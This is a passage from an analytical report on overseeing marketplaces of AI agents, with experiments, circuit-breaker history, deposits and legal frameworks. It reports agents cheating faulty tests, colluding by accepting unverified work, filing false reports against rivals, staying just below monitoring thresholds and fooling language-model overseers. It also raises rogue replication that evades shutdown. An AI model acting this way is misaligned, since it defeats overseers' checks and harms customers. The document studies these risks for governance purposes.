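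Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When the instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, a third of them cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

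Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still copied it. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label matters. The record also shows them how to cheat, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats too.

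The results don't show that sanctions fail in general. The penalty fell on a teammate, and the record omitted its size and whether an agent that copied the cheat would also be penalized. Honest code could not pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

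The timing of warnings made a large difference. When an agent in the team chat warned the others about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already did. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings.

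If a marketplace pays its sellers immediately and reviews their prices ten rounds later, they will already have received any overcharge by the time of the review. The operator could delay part of each payment until the Oracle had checked the round. It should also be careful about what it publishes. The governance graph's notices show each firm its rival's standing without describing the method of collusion, which is probably a better model than a public archive of detailed cases. The log would still need those details so that anyone could check a fine, but agents would not need to read them.

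Once collusion has formed, punishing or replacing the participants may not end it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code under a rule that they could accept a partner's work only after reading its complete log. The channel between them was too small to carry the log, but they earned more by accepting, so they learned to accept work they had not verified. The table shows how often both agents did so after Cahyono introduced a penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance.

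| Model | No penalty | Penalty without explanation | Penalty with an audit message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect, whereas Garra's sellers responded well to unexplained losses. This may be because Garra's penalties grew with the overcharge, because Garra applied them from the start, before the sellers had colluded successfully, or both.

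When Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a new agent running on a different model but kept the same reward, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Letting the agents send complete logs was far more effective against collusion. With the logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, even though they remembered colluding.

For the forty sellers, this suggests that the operator would achieve more by changing whatever makes undercutting unprofitable than by replacing one firm's agents.

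### Agents that report one another

Honest agents' warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's networks, so an operator might ask the sellers to police one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested a simple version of this in three simulated settings: social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each were inclined to break the rules. Any agent could report another, and a single report was enough to remove the reported agent.

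The rule-breakers soon used the reports against their competitors. Some of the rule-breakers ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. In the marketing and chatbot settings, honest agents were removed almost as fast as these rule-breakers were.

The researchers got better results by having a small language model check reports and by giving each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. In their most consistent version, the reputation is:

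*(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))*

*v* is the number of accurate reports, *f* is the number of false ones, and *k* sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If *k* is 3, one false report reduces this to 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and a second to 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. One accurate report raises a new agent's reputation only to 0.75. Each false report takes more accurate reports to offset than the last, so an agent cannot keep a good reputation by mixing false reports with true ones.

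The checker examines an accused agent only when the agents reporting it have a combined reputation of at least 0.67. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent that has made a false report needs support from other agents. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and rule-breaker that Ye and Steinhardt tried. Both the checker and the simulated agents were fairly simple, and a sophisticated agent might learn to deceive the checker.

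Agents may also be poor at punishing one another. In laboratory games where people contribute to a common fund, letting them pay to punish those who give little raises final contributions by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the same option reduced contributions among language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Punishment is also costly to the punisher, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out, so each agent would prefer the others to do it.

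The forty sellers have even less reason to report one another, because each gains $250 per round from the arrangement, but they would have a reason to report a newcomer that undercut them. If a false report could get the newcomer suspended, peer enforcement would help the sellers maintain the division of customers that the operator wanted to end.

The customers have the opposite incentive. Their software can identify which sellers refused to quote a price, and each refusal costs them money. The operator could let this software file reports and give each customer a reputation score, so that customers who filed false reports to get refunds would soon lose influence.

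## Limits built into the marketplace

Reports, fines and suspensions require someone to decide that a particular agent broke a rule. An operator can also limit what every agent in the marketplace is able to do, which requires no such decision. These limits work the same way whether the forty sellers are one actor or forty. They would matter most if a group became dangerous before anyone had recognised it as a group.

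### How general ability could arise in a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, may be a patchwork of agents, none of them general on its own. Most safety research assumes it will be a single system that its developer can test before release.

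Their argument starts from the fact that AI agents differ in their training and tools, so one can often do what another cannot. To write a financial report that no single agent could produce, a coordinating agent might ask a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to run the calculations. Owners also have a financial reason to build such chains, because the strongest model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common protocols make it easier for agents to find and hire one another.

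Part of the argument is weaker now because a single general system looks closer than it did. In 2025, most models could handle only software tasks that took a person less than about three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The argument about cost has held up better, since owners will still want cheap specialists once a general system exists. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea, suggesting that groups of agents that are already general might together become superintelligent.

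A network of agents could change suddenly if somebody introduced a better way of dividing up its work. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which an operator can push a group into a coordinated state just by improving how agents route and read messages. Tests of individual agents would miss the change because every agent stays the same.

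Tomašev and colleagues would monitor the network instead. The main sign would be groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many kinds of work. Monitors would track how difficult those problems are and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also map which agents deal with one another to find stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, especially any that are accumulating resources. Because the change may be gradual, trends might be more useful than any single threshold.

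*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that a computer can quickly check whether a set of skills produces a new ability in combination, given a list of which skills combine to produce which others. But that list is hard to write, because it would have to include combinations nobody has thought of, which are the ones that worry people most.

The forty sellers show none of these signs, since they all do the same job. But the controls that Tomašev and colleagues propose for a patchwork would apply to them too. These controls overlap so that some might catch what others miss, though many have not been implemented.

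### Gates to the outside economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside and outside it can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be useless, so a practical one has a limited number of channels to the outside, each of which the operator defines, monitors and can close. Agents get outside data through approved interfaces instead of browsing the web, and a human approves payments, code or messages before they take effect outside the market.

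Agents could also trade in their own currency and exchange it for dollars only under supervision. A crash in the agents' market would then be less likely to spread to the wider economy.

The operator of the processor marketplace already controls customers' orders and sellers' payouts. It has much less control over how customers use the processor time they buy, since they can run almost anything on it, including more agents.

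### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggers such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. Responses range from raising fees or limiting requests for the fastest-moving agents, or for one part of the market, to pausing all non-essential activity. Full trading would resume once analysts had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

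Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Their experience is relevant because trading programs also act faster than people can follow.

During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 S&P 500 futures contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow fell about 9%, and some shares changed hands for a penny. The circuit breaker for shares did not trigger, because the fall did not reach its lowest threshold of 10%, which in any case stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. each day. But at 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices recovered within minutes.

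According to a newspaper account that Drum (2010) quotes, the CFTC and SEC's joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), found that one firm had hedged its position abruptly but found no manipulation. The trading pause did not identify that firm or stop its program, which kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. The pause helped by giving other traders time to return, so it is a good example of a control that works without anyone knowing who caused the trouble, although one recovery does not prove that the pause caused it.

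US exchanges then lowered their thresholds. Trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The first two halts cannot begin at or after 3:25 p.m.

The 7% halt took effect four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The table draws on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms.

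| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but the Working Group argues that the halts still calmed trading, because prices fluctuated less from second to second after the market reopened. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, also found that returns on average stabilised. Both groups represent exchanges that run these systems, and comparing trading before and after a halt cannot show what would have happened without one. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious dysfunction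 as the index neared the trigger and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### When a breaker makes the rush worse

Chen also thinks a breaker can create the panic it is meant to prevent. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared model markets with and without a breaker. Investors who expect a halt know they may be stuck with their shares while bad news arrives, so some sell early. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell, a feedback economists call the magnet effect.

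Trading data from 2013 to 2020 fit the model. As the market approached the threshold, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely and trading increased. The Working Group replies that the index fell 6.07% on March 11, 2020 without reaching 7%, and that after the four halts it stopped falling at various levels short of 13%. These are only a few days, so the larger dataset is better evidence. But prices are volatile during steep falls with or without a circuit breaker, so the case for the magnet effect also depends on the model.

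Circuit breakers do the most damage when their thresholds are too close to normal price movements. China introduced a 5% breaker in January 2016, and it stopped trading on two of its first four days before the authorities abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

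South Korea has the closest equivalent to a limit on AI agents, because its "sidecar" suspends only trades placed by programs, for five minutes at a time. By late July it had taken effect 72 times in 2026 across the country's two main stock markets, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026). Critics say that traders rush to place orders before it starts and that orders pile up until it ends. Defenders blame the price falls on an overheated market. Several times, prices kept falling until all trading halted. In November, Korean newspapers counted either ten or eleven of these full halts on the main market that year, whereas the United States had had them on only five days since 1988.

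The United States dropped its version of the sidecar in 1999. Hong Kong uses a milder tool, which keeps a stock trading for five minutes within a limited price range. Since the magnet effect comes from the fear of being unable to sell, a limit that lets agents keep trading slowly should cause less of a rush than a full halt.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in its model, a breaker triggered by volatility instead of a price level reduces the magnet effect. Chen similarly advises regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading.

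Neither kind of trigger would catch the forty sellers, because their overcharge is steady and their market looks calm. The operator would need to measure something that reflects the division of customers, such as how many change sellers in a typical ten-round period. A full halt would cut off the customers it was meant to protect, so the operator could instead send a share of each customer's orders to other sellers until the number of switches recovered.

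### Deposits and charges

Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to post a deposit before accepting high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer confirmed malicious or negligent conduct, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool rather than to the operator, who would otherwise profit from finding violations.

The deterrence condition gives the size of the deposit. It must at least equal the $1,250 that each of the forty sellers gains during the five rounds the operator needs for evidence, divided by the extra risk of losing the deposit:

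*Deposit = $1,250 ÷ (p − q)*

Here *p* is the probability that five rounds of collusion lead to forfeiture, and *q* is the probability that five honest rounds do so by mistake.

| Colluding sellers caught (*p*) | Honest sellers wrongly penalised (*q*) | Deposit per agent | Average cost to an honest seller per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | $6,250 | $0 |
| 20% | 1% | $6,579 | $13 |
| 20% | 5% | $8,333 | $83 |
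| 50% | 1% | $2,551 | $5 |

Accuracy matters more than size. If a seller earns $50 per round when it competes, a 5% error rate would drive it out of the market, leaving only sellers that could cover the cost by colluding. With a 1% error rate, the same seller could still make a profit.

The forty deposits of $6,579 would total about $263,000, compared with $3 million if each agent's company had to hold enough capital to cover its full share of the overcharge. The deposit can be much smaller because it has to outweigh only five rounds of gains. But it would compensate customers for only about 26 rounds of one agent's overcharge, so it is mainly useful if it deters overcharging.

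The operator should return a deposit only after it has checked the agent's last rounds, or an agent could collude and leave with its money. Each account would need its own deposit, which makes it more expensive to abandon a penalised account for a new one. But a newcomer that wanted to undercut the forty sellers would also have to deposit $6,579 first. The operator could let newcomers build up the deposit from their takings, but this would weaken deterrence in the early rounds.

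An operator can also charge agents for the harm they do to others, as a government might tax pollution, without anyone having to prove fault. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that becomes slower and less accurate as agents fill it with repetitive material. The operator could compare each new entry with the existing ones, and charge a high fee for one that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that adds something new.

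They also suggest tiny taxes on dealings between agents, to discourage them from flooding one another with requests. In the processor market this could backfire. If each request for a quote were taxed $1, a customer would pay $40 to ask all forty sellers. Many would ask only their usual seller, which would help the sellers keep the customers divided among themselves.

### Separate sub-markets

An operator can divide a marketplace into sections and require agents to go through a monitored gateway to deal with agents in other sections. For instance, an agent that runs code could not directly call one with access to private data. This separation limits how far a failure can spread and makes it harder for agents to combine their skills unnoticed, so it directly addresses the patchwork risk.

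Smaller markets can trigger trading pauses more often. When the Korea Exchange opened an after-hours market in September 2026, its rules for pausing individual stocks took effect 1,637 times on the first evening, about four times as often as during that day's regular session. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* attributes this mainly to thin trading, with limited money spread across about 2,700 stocks and two competing markets.

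Dividing the marketplace could also help the forty sellers collude. In the experiments described earlier, language-model agents kept prices further above the competitive level when there were fewer of them. Splitting the marketplace into ten sections of four sellers might therefore stop the sellers from dividing up customers but lead them to charge openly higher prices instead. Grouping agents by what they do would avoid this, since all forty sellers would stay in one section.

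### Stopping work that agents have passed on

Suppose a customer pays one of the sellers to process some files. The seller divides the job among three other agents, and one of those gives part of its work to a sub-agent on another company's servers. If the operator switches off the seller, the other four agents may still be spending the customer's money and copying its files.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an overseer must be able to track every part of a task that an agent delegates. The signed delegation records used for identification could also serve this purpose. A stop order would follow the records from each agent to those it had hired, and each agent would confirm that it had stopped. For agents that did not answer, the operator could issue permissions that expire every minute unless renewed by the agent that hired them. The sub-agent would then lose access to the files soon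 after the seller stopped, even if nobody could find it. A brief network fault would also interrupt honest work, so the operator would have to balance quick cutoff against uninterrupted work when setting the expiry time.

Stopping connected systems at the same time is hard, even with preparation. In March 2020 the US exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, but staff at the Chicago futures exchange had to halt trading manually about a minute later. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 futures contracts in those gaps, and options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. Marketplaces for agents would need regular joint tests, like those US stock exchanges hold.

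A restart needs rules too, or agents might pay twice or repeat work others have finished. During a full halt in Korea, traders can cancel orders but cannot place new ones. Trading then resumes with a ten-minute auction at a single price, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi tracks U.S. stocks to tank nearly 9% after opening*. Agents could likewise report which parts of a job they had completed and cancel what the customer no longer wanted before continuing.

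### Leaks, looser markets and gamed thresholds

A market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but any channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and do not claim to have solved it. Having people approve outgoing messages does not scale well. If agents sent 10,000 messages an hour and each review took 30 seconds, the operator would need 84 reviewers working at once. Capable agents might also learn to mislead the reviewers.

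No operator can control the boundary alone, because agents confined by one marketplace can reach the outside through another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat the boundary's permeability as a collective-action problem. They recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as agents that manage a university campus's electricity grid, where people can observe leaks across the boundary before much depends on the market.

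Controls also cost money, so sellers may move to a market without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certifying safe agents so that those agents can charge more. Whether this works depends on who is harmed. Collusion harms customers, who pay each seller an extra $250 per round, while a well-designed deposit costs an honest seller about $13 per round plus the expense of tying up the money. Customers who knew the difference would choose the stricter marketplace, and sellers would have to follow them.

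When the victims are outsiders, however, competition between marketplaces favours the loosest one. Someone who rents processor time to attack a hospital's computers gains by moving to a marketplace with weaker rules, and so does a seller that wants the business. Only governments or the companies that supply all the marketplaces could prevent this, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens.

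Agents can also learn where a threshold lies and stay just below it. If the operator acts when fewer than 5% of customers change sellers, the forty sellers could let 6% switch and keep most of the overcharge. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore vary the measurements and keep the triggers secret. Secrecy may also weaken the magnet effect, since traders cannot rush to beat a threshold they don't know. But an owner with many accounts could find the threshold by using each account to test a different level, although deposits would make the tests expensive.

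A governance graph's published rules let a firm check whether its fine was legitimate, and secret triggers conflict with that. The operator could publish the penalties and keep only the exact thresholds secret. Before trading began, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of each threshold combined with a random number, then reveal the threshold and the number afterwards. Sellers could then confirm that nobody had moved the threshold to catch them. They could not judge in advance whether the threshold was reasonable, so someone independent of the operator would have to inspect it while it was still secret.

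## Who oversees the group and who can stop it

Overseeing a marketplace of AI agents involves five jobs: making the rules, watching what the agents do, deciding whether they have broken a rule, stopping them, and hearing appeals. In criminal law, a legislature, the police, a trial court, a prison and an appeal court each do one of these jobs. An independent inspector who checks a marketplace's secret thresholds does only a small part of this work.

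A company that runs a few agents on its own computers can do all five jobs itself. No one can do all five for the forty sellers of processor time, so the law or the operator assigns some of the jobs, and the other jobs are left to no one.

| Model | Makes the rules | Watches | Decides on breaches | Stops the group | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership-type treatment | Legislature and courts | Nobody | Court | Members, hosting companies or the operator, under a court order | Higher court |
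| Registration with a responsible person | Legislature | Responsible person, for their own agents | Regulator | Marketplaces and hosting companies, on the regulator's order | Court |
| Pooled liability | Legislature | Nobody | Nobody (the fund decides only who gets paid) | Nobody | Court, about payments only |
| AI-run company | Legislature, and the owner inside the company | Manager agent, inside its own company | Court | Owner, or the authority that can cancel the company's credentials | Higher court |
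| Rules enforced among the agents | Operator | Monitoring program and other agents | Enforcement program | Enforcement program | Nobody |
| Marketplace limits | Operator | Monitoring program | Nobody (a threshold replaces the decision) | Automatic circuit breaker | Nobody |

### The empty cells

Nobody monitors the group under partnership-type treatment or pooled liability, because courts and funds act only after someone complains. Under pooled liability, nobody can stop the group either, since the fund exists to pay victims. A fund could do so if sellers had to belong to it to trade, because it could then expel a seller, much as an insurer can keep a driver off the road by refusing coverage.

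Marketplace limits are designed to apply without anyone deciding whether a seller broke the rules. This is harmless while the limits are mild. For example, an operator can send a tenth of each customer's orders to other sellers without accusing anyone. But taking a seller's deposit without such a decision may cost the seller money for something it didn't do.

The lack of an appeals process therefore matters, because honest sellers could lose their deposits by mistake. If all forty sellers were honest, and the operator checked each of them every five rounds and wrongly took the deposit in 1% of checks, 300 rounds would involve 2,400 checks and about 24 wrongful forfeitures, worth $158,000 at $6,579 each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that the terms of a shared marketplace name an arbitrator, set standards of evidence, and allow a period for cancelling large transactions.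 Anonymous owners would probably have to identify themselves to use such a procedure. An agent with no owner would have nobody to appeal for it, even if the operator had made a mistake.

When the operator makes the rules, it also controls every other job that anyone does. Most organisations separate duties so that an employee who requests a payment cannot also approve it. Separation matters here because the operator profits from the conduct it polices. If it kept 5% of each sale, it would earn $150,000 from the $3 million overcharge.

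A filled cell can also be misleading, because registration gives every agent a responsible person, but each of these people watches only their own agents. The five known firms could together account for 32 of the forty sellers without any firm seeing how all forty divided the customers.

### Noticing and stopping the forty sellers

Suppose the operator's monitoring program checks ten rounds at a time, owners review their accounts after 50 rounds, and customers compare their bills only at the end.

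| Model | First to notice | Overcharge by then | Able to stop all forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership-type treatment | Customers, after round 300 | $3,000,000 | Operator, if a court orders it |
| Registration with a responsible person | Managers at the five firms, after round 50 | $500,000 | Regulator, through the marketplace |
| Pooled liability | Fund, when customers claim after round 300 | $3,000,000 | Nobody |
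| AI-run company | Owners, after round 50 | $500,000 | Authority that can cancel all the companies' credentials |
| Rules enforced among the agents | Monitoring program, after round 10 | $100,000 | Operator |
| Marketplace limits | Monitoring program, after round 10 | $100,000 | Operator |

The managers and owners who notice at round 50 would have little reason to tell anyone, because what they notice is a rise in profits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that collusion differs from most failures of AI agents because the companies that deploy the agents usually gain, while consumers bear the cost. Under registration or the AI-run company, customers would probably still be the first to complain.

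A firm that switched off its own agents would not end the arrangement, since the remaining agents could take over its customers. It would achieve more by telling its agents to compete for everyone's customers, though it would give up its share of the gains.

The three developers also have some power to stop the agents. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests from a particular account. But all three would have to act to stop the whole group, and none could cut off an agent that runs on a downloaded copy of a model.

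Courts have a broader reach but act more slowly. The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO ran from 2022 into 2023, even though the DAO never defended itself.

The operator could act soonest, but only if it had chosen to measure how often customers change sellers. Its enforcement might also be only partly effective. In the experiment with two firms, fines and suspensions reduced market division, but every run still showed some sign of collusion.

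Legislators could combine the models to cover more of the jobs. For example, they could require the operator to send its monitoring data to a competition regulator. The regulator could then intervene soon after round 10, and the sellers could appeal to a court. The requirement would also give the operator a reason to look for the right pattern, since the regulator could ask why it had not looked.

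### A limit on dividing responsibility

Whoever rules on a breach may also have to divide the responsibility for it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) offers a proof that, in some groups of humans and AI agents, no division of responsibility can meet four modest conditions.

Tibebu and Shemtaga model what they call a human–agent collective, which consists of humans, AI agents, a map of who influences whom, and a causal model that predicts what would happen if one member acted differently. Two scores between 0 and 1 describe how independent each AI agent is of its human supervisor. One is the probability that the agent does something outside the range the supervisor would approve. The other is the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains for someone who knows the supervisor's beliefs. The agent's autonomy is the product of the two, so scores of 0.8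 and 0.9 give an autonomy of 0.72. They also score how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's and how often it contacts other agents unprompted, but these scores do not affect the threshold.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it |
| Foreseeability bound | No member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could have foreseen the outcome |
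| Non-vacuity | At least one member has more than a token share |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100% |

The conditions conflict when influence runs in a loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a trader may change an agent's instructions after seeing its trades, and the agent may change its trades in response. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so attributability rules out blaming anyone else.

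Let *Λ* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, and *n* the number of members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *Λ*, because each member's forecast depends on agents whose choices are partly hidden from it. Under the foreseeability bound, all the shares together can then come to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). Completeness requires them to reach 1, so a full division is possible only if:

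*n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, which means Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n*

The smallest loop in the group sets the limit, which is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

One invented example is a trading business with ten humans and eight agents. Its smallest loop has three members and its lowest autonomy is 0.621. Each member can bear up to 37.9% of the responsibility, so three members can bear up to 113.7%, which is enough to cover all of it. If autonomy rises to 0.7, each member can bear only 30%, and nobody bears the remaining 10%. More audits would help only if they also made the agents less independent, for instance by giving the traders information that only the agents had.

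Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the results matched the formula. They acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent. Nobody has yet measured these autonomy scores in a real business.

A critic would most likely drop the foreseeability bound. Courts usually treat foreseeability as a test that a defendant either passes or fails, and they seldom use the probability of harm to cap the defendant's share. If a driver runs a red light with a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian and hits one, a court does not limit the driver's responsibility to 5%. Employers are liable for some acts they could not have predicted. Without the cap, a court could assign the whole loss to one human in the loop, or make each human liable for all of it.

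The argument for the ceiling is also open to doubt, because an outcome can be predictable even when the individual choices behind it are not. A casino's owner cannot predict a single roulette spin but can be nearly certain that the casino will profit over a year. Similarly, a firm's managers might not know which customer their agent will refuse next but still foresee, by round 50, that customers will keep overpaying.

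Weakening the other conditions does less. If the shares had to cover only 80% of the responsibility, the limit for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to 0.73, and a compensation fund could cover the rest. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the problem disappears if a member may bear responsibility for anything the group as a whole caused. That change alone does not seem to be enough, because they also assume that a member whose actions had no effect on an outcome could not have foreseen it. The foreseeability bound would therefore still reduce that member's share to zero.

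A division of responsibility that met all four conditions might still leave victims unpaid, because AI agents can bear responsibility under the model. If the loop in the trading business consists of one human and two agents, the human's share cannot exceed 37.9%, so at least 62.1% would fall on software that owns nothing.

The theorem does not apply to the forty sellers, because they respond to one another with no human in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga class such groups as governable at any level of autonomy, which is hard to accept when nobody can find the owners of eight of the agents. The theorem could apply if the operator hired a reviewer and the sellers adapted to the reviewer's decisions, because a seller and the reviewer would then form a loop of two, which has the lowest limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend designing systems so that agents do not adapt to reviewers within the same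 round of decisions. This is sensible even if one rejects the theorem, since agents that learn from a reviewer's reactions may learn how to get past the reviewer.

### What current frameworks require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight, but they do not apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and halt them, for example with a stop button. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, human oversight is among the duties that moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028.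 Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

National market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but in practice enforcement cannot begin until member states have set up the authorities (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises and charge them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they fail to take corrective action. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

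The Act therefore fills all five jobs, but only for a system whose provider and user the authorities can identify. It would do little about the forty sellers. Reselling processor time is not on its list of high-risk uses, so the oversight duty would not apply. Even if it did, each agent would have a stop button, but nobody would be responsible for stopping all forty.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI was the only formal framework that dealt directly with agents when Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed the field in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. The government released it in Davos on January 22, 2026 as guidance, not law. It covers systems that "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives". Its four recommendations are to limit risks through design, make humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. Tibebu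 and Shemtaga object that it offers no way to tell when meaningful human accountability is possible. Their formula is a doubtful substitute, but the objection is fair because the five known firms could each name an accountable manager without any of those managers being accountable for the division of customers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, deals mainly with groups that have several owners. It is an analytical framework that imposes no duties and leaves each organisation to choose its controls. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to how much governance the agents share, judged by the interacting pair that shares the least.

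| Tier | Who sets the common rules | Who can stop agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | That organisation, for every agent |
| Federated governance | The participants by agreement, or an operator | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared platform for all of them |
| Open environment | Nobody, though some participants adopt shared standards | Each organisation, for its own agents |

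A company can move up a tier without noticing. When a customer connects their own agent to the company's customer-service agent, the company controls only one of the two agents, but it may still believe that it governs the whole system.

The processor marketplace is a federated setting with one operator. To address collusion in such a setting, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that the terms of participation require every seller to monitor its agents and share the results. Few sellers would do this voluntarily, since they profit from collusion. The platform would look across all the agents for signs such as prices that move together, and slow or pause trading if it found them. These measures would suit the forty sellers fairly well, although the platform would also have to look for refusals to serve other sellers' customers.

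In an open environment, no one has the authority to order a shutdown. The extreme case is rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades attempts to switch it off. Its original owner can prepare beforehand by capping its spending and the number of copies, or by using a model that is not capable enough to replicate this way. Once the agent is replicating, containing it depends on the companies that sell computing power refusing to serve it.

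### Human and automated overseers

These frameworks rely on people stepping in, and whether they can do so in time depends on how fast the agents work. If each round lasts an hour, the forty sellers take 12.5 days to overcharge their customers by $3 million, and customers lose $240,000 during a one-day investigation. If each round lasts a minute, the sellers reach $3 million in five hours, before the investigator has reported.

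People also review badly under pressure. They come to trust automated output, approve requests by reflex after the first few hundred, and lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. An organisation can find the right load by adding known breaches to the queue. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50 when they have plenty of time but only 20 out of 50 on a normal day, the normal workload is causing them to miss half of the breaches. Reserving some decisions for people also helps them keep their skills.

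Automated overseers can keep up with the agents, but they are not necessarily more independent. The operator earns fees from the overcharge whether it uses an employee or a monitoring program as the overseer. Overseers that run on language models also tend to agree with what they read and can be easy to fool. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf in which language-model agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among skilled humans. If a developer trains agents on an overseer's scores, the agents may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it, so the overseer should keep its scores out of training.

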